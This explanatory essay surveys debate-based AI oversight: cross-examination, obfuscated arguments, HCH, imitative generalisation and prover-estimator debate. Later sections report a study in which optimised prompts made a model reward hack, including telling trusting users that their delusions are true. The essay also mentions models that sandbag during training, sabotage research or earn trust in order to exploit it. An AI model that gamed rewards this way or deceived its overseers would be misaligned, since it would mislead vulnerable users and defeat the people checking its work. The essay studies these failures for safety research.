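Breaking arguments into small pieces made it easier to exploit ambiguous words. Suppose Alice has again claimed that there are nine primes up to 20, and the dispute has narrowed to her claim that there are five up to 10. She now says that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true on some reading of "between", but Alice has counted 5 twice, and a judge who looks at only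 one of the claims won't notice.

Something similar happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that a tub would overflow when air escaped from a floating iceberg, because the iceberg would then displace more water. That is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, which sinks lower once the air has gone. But the tub would overflow only if the ice and the air together displaced more water than before, and they don't. An honest debater can explain the trick with enough space, but it is much harder to explain in 250 characters to someone who finds displacement confusing.

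### Questioning a saved copy

The researchers' solution was cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved immediately after she wrote the disputed statement. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it doesn't know which meaning would now help her most. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. Bob can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

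In the primes example, Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copies say it means more than 5 and at most 10, he challenges the claim that there are two such primes, because 7 is the only one. If they say 5 belongs to both ranges, he objects to adding the two totals. If the copies contradict one another, he can show the judge. Alice has to settle on one meaning from the beginning or risk being caught.

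Because people cannot be saved and copied as models can, Barnes and colleagues suggested that human debaters return to the disputed statement, agree on what it meant and replay the debate from there. They report that cross-examination seemed to help, but they give only a few worked examples and no measured success rate. They also worried that training might never converge, since a debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent's copy while staying consistent with its own.

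In theory, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite in their 2023 paper. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, too long for any judge to read, but which a computer could check in exponential time. In the prime-counting game, each disputed claim is short enough to state exactly. But to split a long computation in half the same way, Alice would have to state everything in the computer's memory at the halfway point. If that is too much to write down, she can describe it vaguely and change the details later.

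Saved copies prevent this, because each must answer a question about one spot in the memory without knowing what Bob has asked the others. Consistent answers amount to a fixed document, and Bob can look up any part of it. The proof assumes that Bob knows everything Alice knows, including how her copies will answer, and that both have unlimited computing power. A real debater might know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

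### What a consistent debater can hide

Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, so a debater who consistently tells the same false story can pass. For example, if someone questioned ten saved copies of Claude about how it added 36 and 59, all ten would probably describe carrying the 1. Questioning Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers separately would probably not have helped either, since nearly all of them sincerely denied that position had influenced their choice.

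A stable intuition can also pass this test. If we could save copies of one of the nurses who sensed infections before the blood tests showed them, every copy would give the same warning about the same baby and, if honest, say that she couldn't explain it. Their agreement would be worth knowing, because a hunch that changes each time we ask deserves less trust. But the judge still wouldn't know which signs the nurse had noticed.

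The method might penalise some honest reasoners. People who cannot observe their own grounds but feel they must give a reason may give a different one each time. If a debater departs from its usual explanation one time in ten, an opponent who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one inconsistent answer. The judge could easily mistake the contradiction for dishonesty, when it shows only that the explanation is unreliable. That is still useful to know, as long as the judge doesn't conclude that the original answer was wrong.

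Debate could expose a model's grounds more directly if the opponent named them. Barnes described to Filan a case in which one model recommends a plan and its opponent says the real reason is that the plan would give the model a lot of power. The opponent may be well placed to know this because it is a copy of the same model. But it still has to substantiate the accusation, and showing that the plan would give the model power is easier than showing that the model recommended it for that reason.

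Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which they think would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. An opponent with this access might notice that Claude never carried a 1, and could tell the judge so in one sentence. If the answer rested on a faint pattern across thousands of examples, the opponent might not be able to explain that to the judge as simply.

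## Can debate handle knowledge learned from examples?

In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano continued the physics debates, working from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or a calculation. The other is to learn from data and generalise to new cases. Debate tests step-by-step reasoning, and Barnes thought it probably wouldn't work very well for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

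The prime-counting game suggests why. A claim about primes is made of smaller claims that the judge can check. A nurse's feeling that a baby has an infection may have parts too, but if the nurse can't list them, an opponent who asks for them gets no answer.

In an example Barnes gave from physics, someone who has worked through many problems may distrust an argument because its approach tends to make problems messy. This can be a good reason for suspicion, but a judge without that experience can't check it, and a dishonest opponent can claim to have the opposite feeling. Barnes and Christiano thought such cases were common, and that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify to the same standard. They formed this impression from running debates and didn't measure it.

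The researchers dropped the slinky puzzle because the debaters had videos but no explanation. In one way it was an easier case than the nurse's, because a debater could have played the video to the judge. What a network has learned from a million pictures is spread through its connections, so a debater has no single recording to play.

Debaters could perhaps show the judge some of the data instead. Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), considered debates in which debaters can cite individual training examples. A debater could then defend the label "husky" by pointing to similar pictures that people had labelled huskies. He doubted that this or any of the other practical schemes he listed would be enough without further mechanisms. A faint pattern across thousands of examples may be invisible in the few that a judge has time to look at, and each debater will choose examples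 that help its case.

### Arguments the debater never used

Even an honest debater may have to defend its conclusion with arguments it didn't use to reach it. Barnes and Christiano noted that people often reach conclusions using intuitive shortcuts. In a debate, they have to justify those shortcuts to the judge or lay out the whole argument without them. An expert may also think in concepts the judge lacks, and have to replace a short piece of reasoning with a much longer one.

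Suppose a debater looks at the puzzle about the melting ice cube and immediately thinks that the water level stays the same, because it did in every similar puzzle it has seen. To win, the debater gives the argument about displaced weight. The judge gets the right answer and a sound argument, but the argument isn't faithful, because the debater didn't use it to reach the answer.

How the debater reached its answer matters if the judge wants to know when to trust it again. Suppose the floating ice contains an iron bolt. While the ice floats, it displaces enough water to support the bolt's weight. Once the ice melts, the bolt sinks and displaces only its own volume, so the water level falls. A debater that reasoned from displaced weight could work this out. One that relied on resemblance to earlier puzzles might say again that the level stays the same, and the judge could not have foreseen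 that mistake from the first transcript.

Barnes and Christiano reached this point while looking for a way to recognise obfuscated arguments. One idea was that a dishonest argument differs from the debater's real reason for its belief. Honest arguments can also differ from that reason, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty.

### Could copies of one person keep up with Ramanujan?

Much of the theoretical dispute about intuition concerns HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a hypothetical procedure related to debate. Pace credits the idea to Christiano in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In the procedure, Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, he can give part of a problem to a copy of himself, who can give part of that to another copy, and so on. Debate and HCH both rely on *factored cognition*, the assumption that people can handle difficult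 reasoning if it is broken into small enough pieces. A debate follows one branch of the resulting tree of questions, while HCH works through the whole tree.

Christiano wanted to know whether such a system could understand everything that a given computer program understands. His term for this is that the system *epistemically dominates* the program. Take an observer with expectations E, an overseer A and a program C. The overseer dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity X,

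E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ]

where A(X) is the overseer's estimate of X, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about what A and C believe. For example, suppose the observer learns that A gives a statement a 90% chance of being true and C gives it 20%. If A dominates C, the observer expects 90%, because A has already taken into account whatever C knows.

The definition covers beliefs that the program never reports. Christiano counts any belief we could reasonably infer from its behaviour, such as a chess program's apparent belief that a pawn is worth three moves. The standard is this strict for safety reasons, because a program might propose a computer design with a hidden weakness that an attacker could use. If the weakness is real, an overseer that dominates the program knows about it too.

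In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu doubts that HCH could epistemically dominate a theorem-proving program that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepts that explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved most of them. But Zhu sees no reason to think that such steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results, and knows of no later mathematician who reasoned in the same style. Zhu also allows that HCH might not need to reproduce those intuitions.

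A commenter guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the program, and asked why that should be quick. Christiano hoped that the overseer would need only a fixed multiple of the program's computing budget. The commenter thought the computation needed could grow much faster, perhaps faster than any polynomial in the program's running time. Even if it grew only with the square of the running time, a program that ran for a million steps would take a trillion steps to understand. Another commenter suggested a more modest goal, in which HCH rejects any computation that it can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but HCH would probably have to reject reasoners like Ramanujan, who often couldn't explain how he reached his results.

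Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the objection more simply in a podcast interview, saying that Ramanujan's account of how he solved the street puzzle "does not sound very decomposable". *Intuition*, an essay that quotes the interview, replies that we call a result intuitive when we can't explain it afterwards, and that intuition isn't a separate way of thinking. Someone may feel at once that a conjecture is true, find a short proof two minutes later, and from then on cite the proof instead of intuition, even though the proof wasn't the reason for the original feeling.

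On this view Ramanujan was less unusual than he seems, but that doesn't help debate. The essay points out that the steps of nearly all thinking are hidden from the thinker. Most people can't say how they know that 8 × 5 is 40 or where a thrown ball will land. Each of us has operations like these that we can use but can't break into steps, and some of Ramanujan's were very powerful.

People usually acquire these operations through long experience, and the essay argues that this puts many of them beyond the reach of both debate and HCH. If each of Hugh's copies works for an hour and passes on a written answer, no copy gets the years of practice that make someone an expert. Starting with copies of an expert would help, but the system still couldn't add much to that expert's existing skills.

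### Trusting a hunch because of its record

In another online discussion, Christiano replied that an overseer may use an intuition "because it works". Debaters can argue about whether a process has been right in the past, as they would about any other question. They can't break down the nurse's warning, but they can argue about how often blood tests confirmed the nurse's earlier warnings. The judge then has a checkable argument for trusting the warning, though it doesn't include what the nurse noticed.

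Christiano pointed out a limit to this. Ramanujan's intuition might suggest theorems we can prove and other claims we can't verify. A perfect record on the theorems is equally consistent with his intuition producing true statements in general and with it doing so only when someone can check them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 8% and the second 2%. The remaining 90% goes to the possibility that the process is guessing and is right half the time. After 20 correct answers in a row, guessing is practically ruled out, and the first hypothesis rises to 80% and the second to 20%. Another thousand correct answers would barely change these figures. Both hypotheses predict every success, so the ratio between them stays at four to one however long the record gets.

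So the reply is only as good as our reasons for favouring the first hypothesis before we see any record. Christiano said as much. The person he was answering worried that the second hypothesis might be left with a probability of almost 50%, and Christiano asked where that figure came from. He also thought that a process that was right only in the cases people check would probably not be catastrophic in itself. He saw the serious danger as a process that tells the truth to earn trust and later exploits it.

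For people like the nurse, the second hypothesis is far-fetched. Whether someone later does a blood test doesn't change the infection, so a nurse who can recognise infections should recognise the untested ones too. The hypothesis is harder to dismiss for an AI model whose training rewarded answers only in cases where people could judge them. A model that had learned to say whatever its judges would accept could have the same record as one that had learned to tell the truth.

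Christiano also explains why a good record isn't enough for an overseer to dominate a program. He imagines a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It builds a table of numbers in which each row secretly corresponds to some uncertain fact about the world, fills in the table by a mathematical rule, and outputs the number in the top corner. An overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it is hard to work out what the other rows refer to and whether to believe them. He hopes that finding their meaning won't be much harder than finding the program was, but he doesn't expect every good method to come with an understandable argument for why it works.

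### Writing down what the data teach

Barnes suggested another way to handle knowledge learned from data, called *imitative generalisation*, which Christiano had earlier proposed as "learning the prior". Developers would search for a readable text that contains the lessons of the data, rather than ask a trained network to explain itself. People would then use the text to answer new questions. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

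Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A network trained on them might learn that a husky is a wolf-like dog, or that any picture with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the photographs equally well, but the second fails when a husky stands on grass. People who know about dogs but not breeds would still find the first rule much more sensible.

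The method makes use of that common sense. Let z be a text of instructions for labelling the photographs, xᵢ a photograph and yᵢ its label. The search looks for the z that maximises

log prior(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

People supply both judgements. The prior is how plausible they find the instructions before seeing the labelled photographs. The second term is how strongly they would expect each photograph's correct label if they followed the instructions, added up over all the photographs. By Bayes' rule, the instructions with the highest total are the ones these people should find most probable after seeing all the labelled photographs.

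The following numbers are invented. Suppose labellers have to name the breed in each of ten photographs, five of huskies on snow and five of greyhounds on grass. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Instructions for recognising a husky | Prior | Log prior | Chance given to each correct label | Log-likelihood of ten labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.9 | −1.05 | −5.66 |
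| Any picture with a white lower half | 0.00001 | −11.51 | 0.9 | −1.05 | −12.57 |
| Some kind of dog | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −6.93 | −7.62 |

"A wolf-like dog" is the best of the three explanations. The rule about white pixels fits equally well but is much less plausible, and "some kind of dog" is plausible but useless.

People could not reliably report a log-probability for every text, so Barnes would ask them to compare two texts, or two answers, and train models to imitate their judgements. Those models then do most of the scoring during the search. Once the search has found the best z, people use z to label a sample of the new photographs, including some of huskies on grass. A final model learns to imitate those labels. It does not have to generalise from snow to grass, because people have already done so in their labels.

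The prior counts only once, but each new photograph adds to the likelihood. Suppose the rule about white pixels were slightly easier to apply, so that people gave each correct label a chance of 0.95 instead of 0.9. The description of a wolf-like dog would still score higher with ten photographs, but the white-pixel rule would score higher with 128. One photograph of a greyhound on snow would count heavily against the white-pixel rule, but the example assumes that there isn't one. So the method depends on finding a sensible description that fits the data about as well as the accidental one. A description of the sensible rule may not fit that well if the rule is hard to put into words.

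Debate tests an argument for an answer the debater already has. In imitative generalisation, the text comes first and people use it to produce the answers, so it is at least part of the grounds for those answers. But the text describes a replacement for the original network. If the original network had already learned to look for snow, the text about wolf-like dogs would be a better rule but would wrongly describe how that network works.

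### When a text is not enough

Barnes names several difficulties with using text to record what a model has learned. The text could be far too long for anyone to read in full, although debate might help people find the relevant parts. Searching over long texts is also hard, because there is no simple way to calculate which small changes would improve them. Her biggest worry is that words may not convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. People recognise dogs better from examples than from descriptions, and labellers who look for features on a written list may do worse than those who rely on unconscious recognition. Pictures could help with dogs, but it's much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

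A long text is also hard to judge as a whole. If it makes a thousand independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.004%. In practice the statements will depend on one another, and looking at a few at a time may not show how. Suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die. "The roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 2 or 3" each have a probability of one half, and any two of them are both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true at once. If the third statement is instead "the roll is 1 or 4", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are true a quarter of the time. A person who judges the statements only one or two at a time can't tell these two cases apart.

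Barnes instead proposes letting z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, one unit might be marked as responding to dogs' ears, and the final unit as indicating a husky. To label a photograph, people run the network and read off the result. They also judge whether the notes fit the way the parts connect. If the unit marked "snow" can activate the unit marked "husky" without input from the units for ears, tail or coat, they will find the network implausible and give it a low prior.

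This allows some parts to remain unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. With only text, they would have to analyse the image by calculation, pixel by pixel. With a network that reports floppy ears or a fluffy coat, they can manage the task without knowing how the network detects a coat. But they understand only what is in the notes, so if the grounds we care about lie inside the coat detector, those grounds are still hidden.

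The notes may also be wrong. A unit that responds to snow might be labeled "fluffy coat", and the network would do equally well on the original photographs. The link from "fluffy coat" to "husky" would look reasonable, so people could catch the mistake only by examining how the unit works. Barnes hopes that searching for plausible networks would force the notes to make sense, but she calls this the tricky part.

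Some encouraging evidence suggests that people can learn from a network in this way. Researchers at OpenAI built Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the individual units of several image-recognition networks respond to. Barnes reports that playing with it taught the team a lot about telling dog breeds apart. With the right pictures, people could see differences between breeds that the networks couldn't have explained. Dogs are a favourable case, because human eyes are good at this kind of task. Barnes leaves open whether every network has some form that people could understand. A network may have learned something too intricate for words, with no parts that match any human concept, in which case neither kind of z would work.

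### Learning by rewriting the instructions

Later researchers have used a simpler method to put learned behaviour into readable text. *Prompt optimisation* changes only a model's written instructions and leaves its internal connections fixed. One early method, instruction induction, has a language model describe a task after seeing a few examples. Biddulph's post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) uses the term "legible learning" for methods that store what a system learns in a form people can read. A commenter pointed out that this is a lot like imitative generalisation, and knew of no earlier experiments on that idea.

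*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used an existing method called GEPA. One language model attempts a batch of tasks under some instructions. A stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions get a higher reward on the same batch, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting. When the budget runs out, the method selects the candidate that performs best on a separate set of tasks.

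Researchers built three sets of tasks that reward cheating. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earns reward for following it. In the second, users ask whether a delusional idea is true, for instance whether the new streetlights are watching them. The model earns reward by agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically and by giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. In the third, the model must write a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, such as "deep" and "down", and then list everything that might be wrong with the chain. An automatic grader reads that list, so admitting a flaw can reduce the model's reward.

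The resulting instructions were often very explicit. One set for the delusions task had the model sort users, based on their history, into sceptics, who checked advice with professionals, and believers, who followed it without checking. The model was to debunk the sceptics' suspicions and tell the believers that theirs were true.

Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model on the same tasks by reinforcement learning and read its chains of thought. Among models that cheated often, the optimised instructions described the cheating more consistently than the chains of thought did. In most of the experiments, the researchers asked the rewriting model to look for ways of cheating, because it was otherwise reluctant to suggest them. Another test suggests that the instructions would be easier to monitor than the chains of thought even without this request.

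The researchers then had a language model delete the passages about cheating. The models cheated less often and did better by the standard the researchers actually cared about. This is stronger evidence about grounds than a debate transcript usually provides, because removing a stated reason changed the behaviour. In rare cases, though, instructions that seemed harmless still led to some cheating after the main description of it was deleted.

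The search had no equivalent of the prior in imitative generalisation. It rewarded whatever worked, so on the dog photographs it could easily have produced a rule based on the white pixels. People would have to notice that rule afterwards and remove it, which they can do only if it is in plain language. Other methods of prompt optimisation find apparently meaningless strings that steer a model effectively, so storing a system's knowledge as text doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it.

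Optimised instructions also show only what the model needed to be told. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own work, whatever its instructions were. The instructions therefore didn't need to include this habit, and someone reading them wouldn't have learned of it. This seriously limits their use to an overseer who wants to know what a model has already learned from its training data.

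Biddulph and Carroll offer a partial way around this. They first trained a copy of the model by reinforcement learning, then showed the copy's answers and rewards to the model that was rewriting the instructions. The rewritten instructions put some of what the copy learned into words. But they describe a way to get similar results, which may not be how the copy got them.

None of the three tasks involved grounds that are hard to state. The researchers deliberately chose ways of cheating that a model could carry out without written reasoning, and each can be described in a sentence. Still, in two of the three tasks, the search found no instructions that fully matched reinforcement learning. Biddulph's post suggests that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. The search may also have missed instructions that would have worked, since it made a few large changes to a text,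 whereas reinforcement learning makes many small changes. Showing the search the trained copy's answers significantly raised the final reward in at least one task, so some of the shortfall came from the search. The experiments don't show how much of the rest, if any, came from the limits of language.

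## What happens when an argument is too long to check?

Debate works only if a debater who knows a claim is false can show the judge where the argument for it goes wrong. In the prime-counting game, Bob could always do this because he could count the primes himself. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that people playing the debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find the flaw although both know the conclusion is false.

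Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that someone made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published them. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. One of its factors must be smaller than its square root, so in a slightly simplified version of the example she picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

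1. No prime up to X divides RSA-2048.
2. No prime between X and the square root divides it.

Together these would prove that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob knows that exactly one of them is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factor. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked in the same way and he has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024.

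Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find a factor means very little. The physics debates worried them more. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and they saw no obvious way to tell these from honest ones. But they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

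### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). Together, these imply F. A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, and otherwise it is A.

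She then splits each of these claims in two. To defend A, she picks another even-odds statement B and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She defends A ⇒ F in the same way, using a statement C. That makes four claims, only one of which is false.

| What is actually the case | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
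| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. Alice could have defended A with the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, but then B might be false even when A was true, giving Bob an extra flaw to find. In her version, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true claim and one false one.

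However often Alice repeats this, exactly one of the final claims is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 922 for a 90% chance.

### When an expert only senses a mistake

Suppose a doctor gives a long, careful argument that a baby is well, and a nurse is sure from experience that it contains a mistake but can't say where. Someone who wanted to discredit a sound argument could say the same thing. If the judge can't tell the honest critic from the dishonest one, the objection doesn't help the judge decide whether the argument is sound.

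Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises only to about 53%.

Changing who has to prove their case doesn't solve the problem either. If the critic must point to a flaw, debaters will win with obfuscated arguments. But letting the critic win without finding one means that debaters will lose with sound arguments that are too long to check. The critic could argue that the reasoning looks contrived, but that impression, like the physicist's distrust of a messy approach, may be impossible to justify to the judge.

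Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. They can if the argument is fairly short or robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only when many steps are false. For example, if the conclusion of the 1,024-step argument could fail only when at least a tenth of the steps were false, 22 random checks would expose a wrong conclusion by finding a false step about 90% of the time.

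### Making Alice write everything down

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument. They call the method *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgements are predictable, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however long the argument is.

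The judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, and Bob can find a wrong step by repeating the computation. Alice can no longer argue that RSA-2048 is prime by splitting up the range of possible factors, because she would have to write out a division for each one, and there are far too many. The proof that the number isn't prime is short enough to write in full.

The method also allows for human judgements that vary. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the studies. She leaves one out, estimating that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

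Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, for some fixed K. The number of judgements the judge needs then depends on K and not on the length of the argument. But with the constants in the paper, settling one disputed step would still take millions of judgements, even when K is 1.

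The method requires an argument that people could in principle check in full, so it can't help a nurse who has only a hunch and nothing to write out. A neural network does leave a complete record of its arithmetic. A debate could use that record to establish that the network output "infection", but not that the baby has an infection, because the individual multiplications aren't reasons a person could assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI systems may carry out computations for which there is no argument of manageable length that people could check.

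The obstacle is finding the wrong step, not the judge's reading time. In a 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always knows which step to point to. If he knows only that one of 1,024 steps is wrong, he has to guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. The paper leaves debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

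### Betting against probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice, the *prover*, has to find a mistake in his probabilities. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the rules in full. Somewhat simplified, they are as follows.

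1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the claim, which settles Alice's bet.
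4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
5. When the subclaims are simple enough, Alice makes a last bet and a human judgement settles it.

If Bob's probability was p and the later estimate or human judgement is v, a bet pays Alice

a × (v − p)

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she didn't bet. Bob loses whatever she gains. Later bets carry more weight, so if Bob lies for several rounds, Alice can more than recover her losses once his numbers have to agree with a human judgement.

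Suppose Alice claims that a certain number is prime, and Bob knows from a quick test that it isn't. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. One range does contain a factor, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives her main claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each has a 90% chance of being true. One false subclaim makes the main claim false, so his probabilities are consistent and Alice can't exploit them. She then picks a range, which we can suppose is small enough for the judge to check.

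| Alice's bet on Bob's 90% | No factor in the range (90% chance) | A factor in the range (10% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

On average, Alice gains nothing from either bet unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Bob also has to get the dependence between the subclaims right. If he had treated them as independent, he would have estimated the chance that all ten were true as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Alice could then have profited by betting that his original 0 was too low.

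### What the protocol guarantees

The main theorem compares what Alice earns by being right with what she earns otherwise. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ be a limit on how sensitive a conclusion may be to errors in the subclaims. If Alice answers correctly, knows the answers to all her subclaims and keeps within this limit, her average reward is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

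whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly almost all the time.

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The construction in the proof needs the true answers, which nobody has. The proof also allows Bob an amount of computation that includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

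The condition on Alice's argument is called *ρ-stability*. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer, however these errors depend on one another. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is then at most

ρ × ε

The original version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability by the subclaims' conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected the definition, which now uses each subclaim's overall probability.

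Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose there are 99 studies and the claim is true, but Bob wants to deny it. The table compares a clear majority with a narrow one.

| | 66 studies favour the drug | 50 studies favour the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Studies Bob must overturn to reverse the majority | 17 | 1 |
| Doubt he must cast on each favourable study, if he spreads it evenly | 26% | 2% |
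| What Alice wins by betting on one of them | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Smallest ρ for which the argument is stable | 3.9 | 50 |

Suppose that the claim is split only once and the rules set ρ at 4. If Bob honestly agrees that the claim is true, Alice receives 1/4², or about 0.06. With 66 favourable studies, Bob would lose 0.26 by denying the claim, so he does better to be honest. With 50, he would lose only 0.02, so he does better to lie, and Alice receives less than she should even though she is right.

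The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, because stability lets an honest Alice win. The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds even without it. When arguments are this delicate, the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so it rejects both. This is safe as long as rejecting a true claim does no harm, but rejecting a true warning about a sick baby would be harmful.

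Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It isn't clear how many important questions would fall into either group. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

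If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single model can prove the result of a computation to a much weaker checker, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements it uses were wrong. In their most efficient version, the checker needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε. They suggest making fragile judgements more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people. But their method requires a precise description of the whole computation in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to split a claim during the debate.

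### Relying on debate in practice

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an AI company would have to establish before relying on debate. The example is an AI agent that does research for the company in an isolated data centre and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The company also has to show that a small number of mistakes couldn't cause a disaster.

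Buhl and colleagues' case depends on a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, and they had prover-estimator debate in mind. It also requires human judges who don't make too many systematic errors. The agent must not hold back during training by avoiding high-reward strategies, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The case also needs stability, but they leave the box for evidence of it blank because they aren't sure how to support the claim. They conclude that the overall argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

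Two of the possible objections Buhl and colleagues list concern knowledge learned from examples. It may be hard to train a model to turn what it knows through heuristics into step-by-step arguments, and some truths may be knowable only through heuristics. They are more worried that debaters could argue convincingly for something false, for example by defining a word differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

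They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a model that gives correct answers but a false account of how it reached them still counts as honest. Even a complete safety case of this kind wouldn't show an overseer what the answers were based on.

### What do Bob's numbers reveal?

Bob doesn't have to justify his probabilities, so prover-estimator debate can use a judgement that nobody can explain. To get Bob's probabilities, a developer could take the probability that a language model assigns to the answer "true", or ask the model many times and count its answers. If Bob has learned from thousands of examples to recognise weak arguments, he can give a subclaim 40% without saying why. The nurse could also give probabilities without explaining them, and if they were good, Alice would find it hard to gain by betting against them.

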